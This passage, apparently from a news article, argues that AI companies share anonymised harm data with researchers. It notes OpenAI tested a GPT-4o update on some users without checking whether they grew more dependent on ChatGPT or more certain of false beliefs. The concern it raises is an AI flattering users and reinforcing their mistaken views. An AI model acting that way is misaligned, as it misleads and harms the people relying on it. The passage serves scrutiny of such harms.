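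Companies hold much of the data that could answer these questions. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that didn't end badly. OpenAI may already have even better data from testing the GPT-4o update on a small number of its users. Months later, it could have checked whether those users had become more dependent on ChatGPT or more certain of false beliefs than similar users with the old version. In its published account, OpenAI reports only that the test users seemed to like the new model.
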